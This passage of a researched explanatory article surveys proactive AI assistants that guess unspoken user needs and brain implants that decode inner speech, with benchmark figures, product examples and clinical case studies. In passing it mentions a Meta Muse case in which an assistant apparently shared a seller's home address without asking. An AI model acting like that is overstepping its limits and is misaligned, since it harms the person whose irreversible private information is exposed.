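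The main score averages accuracy on turns with a need and accuracy on turns without one, so a system that always stayed silent would get 50%. IntentFlow scored 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.9% for the base model that Xie and colleagues trained to create IntentFlow. Several of the other systems stayed silent too often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was right on 93.4% of the turns without a need but only 38.9% of those with one. The comparison left out the largest commercial models, which may be too slow for this task. IntentFlow took about 1.5 seconds per turn.

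These figures depend heavily on the prior, meaning how often people need help. IntentFlow offered help on about 15% of the turns where users didn't need it. Because users often needed help in the recordings, up to four in five of its offers could still be good. Suppose a user needs help at only 50 of every 1,000 moments and the error rates stay the same. IntentFlow would help correctly about 42 times and interrupt her needlessly about 141 times, so fewer than one offer in four would be welcome. By Horvitz's rule, that would justify asking a quick question but not adding an unrequested calendar hold.

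Another weakness of the edited lists is that people may approve a need in hindsight that they never felt at the time. Yang and colleagues found this problem when 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of their days and then marked when help would have been acceptable. They note that a volunteer might not mark a long spell of sitting, yet accept a reminder to stand up once she saw it. The recording can't show whether she already wanted to stand up or the reminder made her want to.

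*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone logs that a smartphone manufacturer collected from 90 volunteers during March and April 2024. The volunteers wrote a short description of their intention when they switched apps. This produced 13,149 intentions, each paired with the taps and swipes that carried it out. Language models and an automated phone agent generated another 59,362, bringing the total to 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. All the test cases came from the volunteers.

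The first of the models' three tasks was to divide a stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. Training on the data raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, at dividing the actions from 12% to 100%. But its descriptions scored only 0.49 for similarity to the reference descriptions, where 1 would be a perfect match, mostly because they were too general or left out details. The second task was to predict what the user would do next. The best trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, named the right category 54.2% of the time, up from 37.8% before training. Qwen-max was the best of the commercial models, at 48.5%. The others included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

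The third task was to carry out the intention. The best version of the system completed 22.7% of tasks when it acted on its own prediction of the user's intention, and 47.6% when Yan and colleagues gave it the actual intention. Poor guesses therefore cut its completion rate by about half.

A user's own statement is better evidence of intent than an outsider's opinion. But these users described things they were already doing on their phones, so the real data leave out intentions that were never acted on, such as those of someone who wanted to call her sister all evening but never picked up the phone. In the prediction task, an answer is correct if it matches what the user did next, whether or not she would endorse that action.

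*Do You Even Know What I Want?*, from November 2026, includes a planning experiment in which the right answers were certain because the experimenters had hidden the goals themselves. They generated 500 puzzles in five settings, such as stacking blocks and operating satellites. Each puzzle had several goals, and the experimenters removed at least one from the version they gave the language model. They also gave the model the plan that the human expected the machine to follow, which contained clues to the missing goals. For example, if the plan included calibrating a camera, the human probably wanted a photograph.

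Without asking questions, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 75% of the hidden goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, and found all of them in 56% of the puzzles. In the satellite puzzles it found 55% of the goals, but found all of them in only 15% of the puzzles. The experimenters then told the models to ask questions first. This raised Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. Both models also became more likely to add goals that the human did not have. Averaged across the settings, the share of Qwen's answers with an invented goal rose from 11% to 36%.

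The answers the models received may have been part of the problem, because another language model played the human. It sometimes gave false information and sometimes simply listed the goals, which left nothing to infer. The prompts also told the models to name the goals, which weakens the finding that no model asked a question unprompted. The experiment shows that mid-sized open models struggle to recover a complete set of goals even with unusually good clues. However, the hidden goals were precise and fully formed, unlike many unspoken wishes.

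*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), published that November, describes another test, using a desktop assistant named Coco. An observer model receives screenshots, notes what the user is doing, guesses her immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. Coco treats a decision to offer help as right if she engages with the offer and wrong if she rejects it. It also looks back for moments when it should have offered help, such as when she repeated the same operation several times or asked an AI for help soon afterwards.

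Shao and colleagues built their benchmark from 108 recorded sessions of computer tasks, with a language model playing four invented users. One liked to automate as much as possible, while another wanted help only when stuck. At each of 3,279 points, the model decided whether the user it was playing would want help. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the observer, learning from feedback raised the average F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.39 when it was given the user's full description instead.

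The false-alarm rate also rose from about 5% to 25%, a roughly fivefold increase that Shao and colleagues call "slightly higher". Almost all the improvement came from two of the four users. F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for the user who liked automation, but stayed at 0.39 for the one who wanted help only when stuck. Coco had mostly learned to help people who want a lot of help. On average, a little under half of its offers were welcome, which is fine for suggestions that take a second to dismiss. The users were simulated by a language model, so the test cannot show that real people with those preferences would have wanted the same things.

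### When people welcome unrequested help

Shao and colleagues then gave Coco to ten people, who used it on their own computers for a week. They counted a thumbs-up as a success, a thumbs-down or a dismissal as an unwanted offer, and a direct request for help made while Coco was silent as a miss. The average F1 score based on these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six received some later.

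All ten participants used the version that learned, so some of the rise may have come from people getting used to Coco and finding more uses for it. The larger problem is that if a participant wanted help, said nothing and got none, the data recorded no miss. Shao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they may have undercounted misses for this reason. The study therefore gives decent evidence about which offers people accept, but very little about how many unspoken wishes Coco failed to detect.

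Shao and colleagues also examined what Coco had learned from working with one of the researchers. By the second day, it had a crude rule to offer help when a "TODO" was visible in a document. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when the user was only scrolling past one. By the seventh, it had learned to leave the user alone when the task was to insert material already checked. These rules are sensible, but a user probably wouldn't specify them all in a settings menu.

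ProAgent's ratings were higher, but they came from an easier test. The 20 volunteers rated help that the system had generated from recordings of their own days. 85% said they would use it in daily life, and 75% said it was not intrusive, with the rest neutral. But they only had to imagine being interrupted, and an imagined interruption is easier to forgive than a real one in the middle of a conversation.

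Their comments are more informative than the percentages. They liked arrival times and discounts but disliked assistants that asked whether they needed help. In Horvitz's terms, a vague question interrupts people without helping them, whereas an arrival time can be read or ignored at a glance. Some valued price comparisons for expensive goods but not for groceries, and others thought they felt like advertising.

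Xie and colleagues had 20 people rate PASK in each kind of setting, and most scores were three or four. Ratings were highest for learning and lowest for daily life, the least structured setting, where a few people gave it one or two. Many needs are predictable in a lecture, because anyone who has just heard an unfamiliar term may want a definition, but a pause in conversation at a family dinner could have many different meanings.

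Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* that a writer who stops typing may be concentrating, stuck or rereading. So they let 16 people design their own AI partners and write with them for a week. Participants chose a partner's role, such as finding evidence for claims, and an event that would prompt it to check the draft, such as a pause. They then described when it should speak, for instance when a claim had no support.

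The participants often ignored suggestions to avoid losing their flow. They used others to find ideas and monitor their own writing. They found the partners less intrusive when a suggestion appeared as a small visual cue and its wording did not tell them what to do. Zhang and colleagues describe setting up the partners as a kind of planning, in which people anticipated where they would have trouble. This makes the system's job much easier, because the writer has already said what kind of help she wants and roughly when, and the system only has to recognise the occasion.

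Systems in homes have less information from which to guess what people want. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that learns a schedule from the way people adjust it. The participants liked it overall but found its learning less useful than they had expected, partly because it could not tell why someone had changed the temperature. For example, someone who turns up the heating on a Tuesday because she has a fever does not want the thermostat to repeat the change every week. The thermostat could have asked for the reason, but a badly timed question is also annoying. Yan and colleagues cite research on smart speakers which found that a person's mood, activity and company affect whether she is open to being approached.

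### Products that start without a prompt

Companies have begun to sell assistants that do some of this, and most make the unprompted part easy to ignore. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025. According to its announcement, Pulse uses a person's past chats, saved memories and feedback to do research overnight, and presents the results as cards in the morning. If she connects her email and calendar, it can also use them, for example to draft a meeting agenda. A poor guess wastes a few seconds of her time, so under Horvitz's rule Pulse can act on fairly weak evidence.

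Google's Magic Cue, which arrived on Pixel phones in the same year, uses sources such as messages, email and the calendar to suggest information when the user may need it. If a friend texts to ask where dinner is, the phone can find the address in the booking and show it without being asked. The friend receives the address only if the user taps to send it.

Meta's Muse takes more actions in the outside world, and Horvitz's rule helps to explain why the Facebook Marketplace case caused alarm. C is large because nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has it, and asking the seller a short question would have been very little trouble.

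*ZIA* (2025), short for "Zero-Input AI", proposes a system that would detect wishes directly from the body, which none of these products claims to do. It would combine gaze, heart rate and electrical brain activity with the time, the place and the user's history to infer their intent within a tenth of a second, without any command. The predicted accuracy is 85 to 90% with brain signals included, but this figure is based on theory, and the paper reports no test on users.

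## Laboratory decoding of inner speech and meaning

ZIA's predicted accuracy depends partly on brain signals, and laboratories have measured how much these signals reveal. The best results come from people with implants who try to speak. The New York Times (2025) described Casey Harrell, who lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, surgeons placed four arrays of tiny electrodes in his motor cortex, the region that sends commands to muscles. As he tried to speak, a computer learned to predict almost 6,000 words with 97.5% accuracy. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the implant later reached 99% over two years of independent daily use.

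A device this good at picking up attempted speech might also pick up words that its user never meant to say aloud. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, looked for this in four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex. They also hoped inner speech could offer an easier way to communicate, because attempting to speak is slow and tiring for people with paralysis. Three participants had ALS and one had had a stroke. Participants T12, T15 and T16 could still make sounds, though strangers could not understand them, while T17 could move only his eyes.

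### From electrodes to a sentence

Suppose T12 silently says "I need good music", a sentence from one of the experiments. Each array in her brain has 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long, which record the electrical activity of nearby neurons. The system samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filters out slow changes. Every 10 or 20 milliseconds it calculates two numbers, called features, for each electrode: how many times the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly tracks how often nearby neurons fired, and the power of the filtered signal. The system also corrects for drift in firing rates during a session.

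A neural network that retains information about recent activity then uses the features to assign probabilities, every 80 milliseconds, to silence and to each of 39 phonemes, the smallest units of speech sound. When a participant silently says "good", the most probable phoneme should be G, then a short vowel, then D. The experimenters train the network on sentences that participants say silently on request, so they know which phonemes should appear and in what order. They cannot know when each phoneme occurs because the participant makes no sound, so they use a training method that allows for every possible timing.

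Finally, a language model searches for the sentence that best fits both the phoneme probabilities and ordinary English. If the network rates G and F as about equally likely, the language model chooses "good music" over "food music" because people write it more often. Kunz and colleagues built their main language model from web text and a pronunciation dictionary of 125,000 words, and for T15 a second, larger model re-ranked the candidate sentences. Because the language model can choose only words in its dictionary and favors common phrases, it tends to produce fairly sensible English even from a poor recording.

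### A quieter version of attempted speech

Kunz and colleagues began with seven short words, including "ban" and "though". Participants tried to say them, mouthed them, imagined saying them in different ways, heard them and read them silently. Guessing would identify the right word 14.3% of the time. For participant T12, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say and 72.6% of those she only imagined saying. For T16, it identified 92.1% of the words she heard and 80.0% of those she tried to say. The same patch of cortex therefore carries information about other people's words as well as the user's own.

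In the recordings, inner speech also looked like a weaker version of attempted speech. Averaging the features for one word gives 128 numbers per array, which researchers can treat as a point in a 128-dimensional space. The seven points for inner speech formed roughly the same arrangement as the seven for attempted speech, but were closer together. In T12, the distances between imagined words were about 52% of those between attempted ones.

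Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder only on attempted speech and then gave it recordings of inner speech. It decoded the inner speech better than chance in all three participants they tested. A device sold for decoding attempted speech could therefore accidentally pick up some of what its users say to themselves, even if the company never trained it on inner speech.

Fortunately, another difference separates the two. When Kunz and colleagues mixed attempted and imagined words at random within one session, the whole cluster of attempted words sat some distance from the cluster of imagined ones. They called the direction from one cluster to the other the "motor-intent" dimension. If **c**ₐ is the centre of the attempted words and **c**ᵢ the centre of the imagined ones, the direction is

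**v** = (**c**ₐ − **c**ᵢ) / ‖**c**ₐ − **c**ᵢ‖

They then removed this component from each recording. The classifier still identified the words about as well as before, but it more often confused attempting a word with imagining it. The component was present even in T17, who makes no visible movement when attempting or imagining a word, so it does not depend on the muscles responding.

Despite its name, the "motor intent" signal marks an effort to speak, which is much narrower than an intention in Bratman's sense. If a user of an inner-speech device thinks "yes" to answer a question, and later thinks "yes" to herself when she finds her glasses, she makes no effort to speak either time. The signal therefore can't show which "yes" she meant for the device.

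To decode whole sentences, Kunz and colleagues collected up to an hour of inner speech from each participant and combined it with earlier recordings of attempted speech. Participants could choose how to imagine speaking, and T15 eventually imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out. The decoder then worked in real time while participants silently said new sentences shown on a screen.

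With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, which only T15 and T16 tried, it ranged from 26% to 54%. These large-vocabulary rates are rough because the three tests used only 15, 25 and 29 sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the highest rate is 42.5% to 65.3%. Participants still preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural.

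Newer results are better, but it's hard to say by how much. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who received two wireless implants in September. After more than a month of training, her system decoded attempted speech at about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy, and "silent speech" at about 110 characters a minute with over 90% accuracy. Researchers use "silent speech" to mean either mouthing words without a voice or inner speech. If she was mouthing the words, her result is closer to attempted speech than to what T15 did.

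### Inner speech without instructions

In the sentence tests, participants knew which words to say and wanted the machine to recognise them. To get closer to private thought, Kunz and colleagues designed tasks that people usually solve by talking to themselves, but did not tell participants to do so.

T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them before moving a joystick in those directions. Decoders distinguished between sequences that differed in only one arrow more accurately than the 50% expected from guessing, whichever of the three positions differed. They failed when T12 had to remember only one arrow, which required the same kind of movement without any rehearsal, and when she memorised a shape and drew it. These failures suggest that the signal did not come from planning the hand movements. Decoding was better when Kunz and colleagues asked her to remember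 the arrows in words than when they asked her to picture them. The effect was weaker in T16 and appeared only once she had started to respond.

In another task, T15 and T16 silently counted shapes of one kind and colour in a grid of 100. Kunz and colleagues restricted the language model to the numbers from one to twenty and made it predict each number without regard to the one before. The decoded numbers tended to rise, by 0.48 per step for T15 and 0.33 for T16, where a perfect count would rise by 1. This is good evidence that silent counting leaves a trace in the recording, but the decoder was far from transcribing the count. With the ordinary 125,000-word language model, it produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, even though every grid contained at least ten shapes to count.

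The most open-ended test used prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie". The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for participant T15 and 9.3 for T16. When the prompt was to clear their minds, it still produced an average of 5.8 and 4.6 words. Those words may have come from stray thoughts, or the decoder may have been turning noise into English. Nobody can tell, since there was no correct sentence to compare them with. Most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish it, partly because they could not know whether it represented what the participants had thought and partly to protect the participants' privacy. They concluded that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

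### Silence training and the keyword lock

Kunz and colleagues tried two ways to keep private speech out of the output. One, for devices that decode attempted speech, was to train the network on recordings of both attempted and inner speech, with every inner sentence labelled as silence. In tests on stored data, the network decoded attempted speech about as well as before and almost stopped responding to inner speech. They have not yet tested this method in real time.

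Silence training requires trusting the developer as well as the technique. The user has to supply recordings of her inner speech, labeled as silence, so that the network can learn to ignore it. If the developer labeled the same recordings with the correct words instead, the network would learn to decode her inner speech.

Silence training also doesn't help someone who wants to communicate by inner speech. For such users, Kunz and colleagues designed the system to produce nothing until the user silently says a keyword. They chose "chittychittybangbang" because people rarely say it and it has an unusual series of sounds. T12 silently said 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword first and once without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). After it detected the keyword, its word error rate was about 43%, even with a vocabulary of 50 words.

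The published results do not show whether the single error was a missed keyword or a false unlock. The difference matters because a missed keyword means the user has to repeat it, while a false unlock exposes a private thought. If the error was a false unlock, the false-unlock rate was one in 40, or 2.5%. If it was a missed keyword, there were no false unlocks, but with only 40 trials the true false-unlock rate could still be as high as about 7%.

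A small rate adds up because people may talk to themselves all day. If each private sentence has a probability p of unlocking the system, the chance of at least one false unlock in n sentences is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a user silently says 1,000 separate sentences in a day, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| False-unlock rate per sentence | Expected false unlocks a day | Chance of at least one that day |
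|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (1 in 40) | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 0.05 | 5% |

To keep false unlocks to about one day in 20, the rate would have to be near the bottom of the table. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take around 60,000 private sentences with no false unlocks.

The false unlock rate in daily use could be much lower than 2.5%. Half the sentences in the experiment began with the keyword, so Kunz and colleagues built a language model that treated its presence and absence as equally likely. A designer could set the language model to treat the keyword as rare, which would reduce false unlocks but make the system miss more genuine attempts to unlock it. No setting would prevent false unlocks when a user has the song from *Chitty Chitty Bang Bang*, which contains the keyword, stuck in her head.

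The harm from a false unlock also depends on what the decoder controls. If it only puts text on a screen that the user can clear, a few false unlocks a day might be tolerable. If it sends commands to an assistant that can spend money, Horvitz's rule has to weigh a much greater harm from an unwanted act, and the assistant should ask the user to confirm.

### Recording from outside the skull

Few healthy people would have brain surgery just for convenience, so a consumer product would probably have to record from outside the head. Comparing results in this area takes care. In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that picking a candidate from a list, reconstructing a meaning and transcribing exact words need different tests, even though all of them can produce text.

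In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues published the best-known attempt to reconstruct meaning, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Three volunteers each listened to about 16 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. A language model generated possible continuations of a sentence, a second model predicted the brain response to each, and the decoder kept those whose predicted responses best matched the recording. Blood oxygen changes over several seconds, during which a person can hear many words, so the output was a loose paraphrase. The method also recovered some of the gist when volunteers silently told themselves a story.

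Tang's decoder needed the volunteer's cooperation. It worked poorly on people who had not supplied training data, and volunteers could defeat it by silently doing something else, such as naming animals. In a follow-up, Tang and Alexander Huth adapted a decoder trained on other people to a new person, using roughly an hour of that person's brain scans. The new person could watch silent films during the scans instead of listening to stories, but still had to lie motionless and pay attention.

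Tomoyasu Horikawa's "mind captioning", published in 2025, generates text from brain activity related to scenes rather than words. Volunteers watched short video clips in an fMRI scanner and later recalled some of them. A decoder learned to predict, from the brain activity, the numerical features that a language model assigns to captions of the clips. The system then builds a description by repeatedly replacing words and keeping the changes that bring the text closer to the decoded features. It could describe both watched and recalled clips, though the recalled ones less accurately, even without data from the brain's main language areas. The system composed the captions, and the volunteers may never have put the scenes into words themselves.

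Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, is fast enough to follow individual words. Meta's Brain2Qwerty has had the most attention. Frontier's *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026) reports that 35 volunteers briefly memorised sentences and then typed them. With MEG, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, from 18% for the best participant to 47% for the worst. With electroencephalography (EEG), which is much cheaper and easier to wear, it got 65% wrong. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presents the system as a path to communication without surgery. But *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) notes that the volunteers were healthy people using a keyboard. Their brains were controlling finger movements, which inner speech does not involve.

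Decoding scores are much lower in MEG studies of imagined speech. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping*, Maghsoudi and Shamma (2026) recruited 17 musicians, who are used to keeping time in their heads. The musicians memorised two Bach melodies and two passages from *A Visit from St. Nicholas*, each 27 seconds long, then heard or imagined each one ten times while watching a visual metronome. A classifier correctly identified which of the four pieces a person was hearing 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For imagined pieces it scored 30%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

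Maghsoudi and Shamma improved on this by training a model to convert the response to an imagined piece into the response the person would have had on hearing it. Accuracy rose to 34%. A word decoder trained only on heard speech could then rank the right word higher than chance among 76 candidates. The method needed no recordings from the person whose words it was decoding, which is an advance on decoders that need hours of individual training. However, that person still had to memorise the poem and imagine it in time with a metronome.

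Decoding works even less well with EEG. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) describes an earlier study by Csaky and colleagues that used five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Decoders were right 30 to 40% of the time when a participant read the words silently, but did no better than guessing when the participant said them inwardly. For their own study, Marquardt and colleagues recorded one person reading Sherlock Holmes stories for 49 hours, one word at a time. Their decoder extracted some information about which word the person was reading, including fairly rare words. Removing the electrodes over the visual areas reduced this information by about a third, which suggests that part of the signal came from seeing the word and would be missing when someone is just thinking.

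### When the language model supplies the words

Poor recordings give the language model more influence over the text. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues measured this in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (September 2026), using data from 13 of the same musicians. Their improved decoder, working from brain data alone, chose the right word 14.2% of the time when the musicians heard the poem and 7.1% when they imagined it. Decoders trained on scrambled data scored about 4% in both cases, so imagined speech left a detectable but weak signal.

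They then added GPT-2, an old and small language model that estimates which word should come next. For each candidate word, the system calculates

score = (1 − α) × brain score + α × language score

where α is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 only the brain score affects the ranking, and at 1 only the language score does. In the main test the brain data first narrowed the choice to a handful of words, and GPT-2 used the words decoded so far as context.

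Decoding worked best at an intermediate α for both heard and imagined speech, but the best α was higher for imagined speech, and the improvement over brain data alone was larger. Ranking the candidates by brain score alone worked better than ranking them by language score alone for heard speech, but worse for imagined speech.

In a made-up example, a woman silently says, "I want to go alone." After "I want to go", the brain score is 1.0 for "alone" and 0.4 for "home". The language score is −0.5 for "alone" and 1.5 for "home", because "I want to go home" is much more common. With α at 0.2, "alone" wins by 0.70 to 0.62. With α at 0.5, "home" wins by 0.95 to 0.25. The recording is identical in both cases and favours the word she actually said, but at the higher α the decoder chooses "home" because more people would say it.

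Raising α is still reasonable if the aim is to get more words right on average. Like the prior in Bayes' rule, it makes the system more accurate for people who say what most people say. But the mistakes will tend to be fluent and believable, so a reader who would notice an error like "I want to go lamp" would miss one like "I want to go home". These mistakes will mostly affect people with unusual things to say.

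In the same experiments, when Maghsoudi and colleagues gave GPT-2 the true preceding words, accuracy kept rising until nearly all the weight was on GPT-2's predictions, and the brain data added little. A version of their decoder trained only to match GPT-2's representations of words beat chance even on a recording of all zeros, which contains no information from a brain, because it had learned to choose frequent words. They fixed this by also training it to match the sound of the speech.

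The small study used two short passages, a closed list of words and known word timings. GPT-2's training data may also have included *A Visit from St. Nicholas*, which is widely available online. That would make the language model look more useful than it would be for private thoughts. But it would not easily explain the difference between heard and imagined speech, because both used the same passages. Maghsoudi and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer language model.

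Implants reduce the problem but don't remove it. The decoders of Kunz and colleagues also depend on a language model, but a clear recording of attempted speech leaves the model fewer words to choose between. If a decoder wrongly produces "home", a user who sees the word on a screen can correct it, but if the text goes straight to an assistant, the user may not learn of the mistake until a taxi arrives.

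### Reasons to expect better decoders, and obstacles

Better hardware is one reason to expect progress. T12, T15 and T16 each had 256 electrodes, and only some of them were in places that carried useful information about speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, uses about a thousand. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* describes a March 2026 demonstration from the company's VOICE trial, in which the implant turned the silent speech of Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, into audible words in a copy of his voice from before his illness. The demonstration shows that the device can do this for one person, but Neuralink has not published figures on how often it gets his words right.

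Marquardt and colleagues found that accuracy also rose steadily each time they multiplied the amount of training data, with no sign of levelling off. They cite work by Sato and colleagues, who recorded 175 hours of EEG from one person reading aloud and picked the right speech segment out of 512 candidates 48.5% of the time. With only about three hours of the data, accuracy collapsed. Each further gain of the same size requires doubling the recording time, so someone who has already spent 49 hours in an EEG cap would need another 49 for the next gain. Researchers can reduce this burden by pretraining decoders on recordings from many people and tasks, which has already helped with imagined speech.

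However, it may be impossible to collect the data needed to decode spontaneous inner speech. A decoder must be trained on examples of brain activity paired with the words the person was thinking. Marquardt and colleagues argue that researchers would already need a working decoder to get those words for spontaneous inner speech. Researchers could interrupt people and ask, but a person who reports having thought "I like bananas" cannot say whether it was half a second or a second and a half ago, and EEG patterns change within hundredths of a second. They could instead tell people what to think and when, but bored volunteers' minds wander, and researchers cannot tell from the recording when this happens.

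This argument is a little too strong. In the counting task, Kunz and colleagues could work out roughly what T15 was saying to himself without telling him to say it, because the grid determined the answer. Researchers could collect more data from such tasks, for instance by asking people to rehearse phone numbers or plan a route through a maze. But inner speech is most orderly in these situations, so a decoder trained on them might do badly with the half-sentences that go through someone's head in the shower.

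The arrow task worked well in T12 but only weakly in T16, and the location of the electrodes that carried inner speech varied between participants. Much thinking also does not seem to need words. Langtree (2026) notes in *Neuralese Recurrence* that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their ability to use language, can still do arithmetic, reason logically and play chess.

### From cued words to a wish

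Decoding sentences that a user silently composes for the device is a fairly small step from decoding sentences shown to her on a screen. She cooperates, can repeat herself, and can say whether the output is right, which also gives the decoder new training data. Implants will very probably do this well for some people within a few years. Error rates would have to fall a long way from those of 2025, but the decoding of attempted speech has already improved enough for people to use it every day.

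Free inner speech is harder to decode because the user is no longer helping. Decoders can already partly recover short pieces of it, such as a number someone is trying to remember, and could plausibly recover recognisable phrases from some implant users by the early 2030s. A faithful running transcript of a person's thoughts is much less likely in that time. Researchers would struggle to show that such a transcript was faithful, and better language models could make a wrong one more convincing. Producing a transcript from outside the skull, without the person's cooperation, looks remote on present evidence. The EEG result for five inwardly spoken words was no better than guessing, even though the participant was cooperating.

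When a thought is wordless, the decoder has to supply the words. Horikawa's captions are the best sign that this can work, at least for concrete scenes. Researchers could check the captions because they knew which clip each volunteer had watched. They could not check a caption this way if someone were wondering whether to leave her job, and they may not agree on what a correct caption would be.

None of these experiments attempted the last step, inferring a wish from a thought. Even a perfect transcript would not show which words expressed a wish, and a perfect caption of a mental image would not show what the person wanted. If a woman pictures her sister's kitchen, a caption might correctly describe yellow tiles and a kettle on the stove, but she may want to phone her sister or be trying to remember where she left her umbrella.

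## Implants that act before the user is aware

A few implants already respond to brain activity that comes before their users consciously try to do anything, or before they notice a mistake. Most of the evidence for this comes from single cases, so the users' own descriptions matter as much as the recordings. No implant can yet work out what someone wants from a mental picture, such as an image of a kitchen.

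### A piano that seemed to play itself

A car crash in 2008 left Nancy Smith paralysed from the neck down. She later joined Richard Andersen's clinical trial at the California Institute of Technology. Like most people with BCIs, she had electrodes in the motor cortex, but she also had some in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) reports that when she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the system produced tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". It seemed to her that "the keys just automatically hit themselves". According to Andersen, the decoder had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried.

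Smith had already decided to play the song, so the device acted early only on the notes. Her account is good evidence that a BCI can do what its user wants without the user feeling that she did it. It can't show by itself that the device was reading her brain early, because a player piano with the melody stored inside might have felt much the same. Andersen's claim therefore depends on the recordings and on some measure of when she began trying to play.

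### A slip that the system catches first

Synchron, a brain-computer interface company in New York, places its device in a blood vessel on the surface of the motor cortex. Users choose options on a screen by imagining they are moving a foot. In unpublished work, the company's researchers found a signal that appears just before a user selects an option she did not intend, so the system can detect the mistake slightly before she does.

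Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, told Scientific American that automatic correction would make the device faster, but that the system would then be acting on the user's behalf. In one way this is less troubling than the piano example, because the user never meant to choose the option being corrected, so an accurate correction would serve her intention better than her own selection did.

Accuracy is the difficulty, and Synchron has not published any figures. Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections, 50 of them mistaken, and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag 45 of the mistakes, but also 95 of the correct selections. Reversing every flagged selection would raise the number of errors from 50 to 100. With mistakes this rare, the detector would have to be more than 95% accurate for automatic reversal to reduce errors. Even then, the system would need to know what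 the user had meant to choose, which is obvious with two options but not with twelve. Asking the user about the 140 flagged selections would be slower, but it would leave the choice with them.

### Replies that Grok drafts

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. By his own account, he typed some text by moving a cursor with the implant, then asked Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, to expand it into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told MIT Technology Review. A commentary from CAFE goes further, describing Grok as turning his thoughts into polished sentences.

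Grok may propose words that Smith has not yet thought of, but he can read a draft before he selects it. Nancy Smith had no such chance to stop a note. Reading drafts first protects him less if rejecting one means another slow round of typing, because he then has a reason to accept a sentence that is only roughly what he meant. CAFE raises the case of a patient stating his medical preferences, where an invented detail could change his treatment.

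Smith would like a more personal model, trained on his past writing, that answers with his opinions and style. It would probably need fewer corrections, but it would rely on his past opinions, and when it got his current ones wrong, even his friends might not notice. Whether drafted replies gradually change a speaker's views is a separate question. Smith's satisfaction with the device is easy to understand, because he compared using his previous system to living like Batman, since it tracked his eyes and worked only in dim light.

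### Warnings of a seizure

One kind of implant gives users information about their brains that they could not otherwise get. In an Australian trial, surgeons implanted a device in fifteen people whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs. The device learned the patterns that preceded each person's seizures and sent forecasts to a handheld unit, but took no action itself. The user decided whether to take medication or move somewhere safe.

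For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four reported more confidence or control. Patient 6 came to feel that the device was part of herself, which philosophers call embodiment. It was "like an alien at first", she said, but later "it became me". She could bake and shower safely, and felt that nothing could stop her.

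Patient 3 had the opposite experience, estrangement, and felt like a stranger to herself. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic. Her device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again. Patient 4 ignored the warnings.

A user can feel more in control without having more control. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that Patient 6's sense that she could do anything may have been a distorted view of her abilities. A forecast can miss a seizure, and a user who trusts it completely may then be in more danger than one who doesn't.

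Interviews like these can establish that an experience occurs and what it is like, but not how common it is or who is likely to have it. One of the six people interviewed reported serious distress. Even if the six had been a random sample of future users, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. But they were volunteers from an early trial, all with the same illness and the same kind of device.

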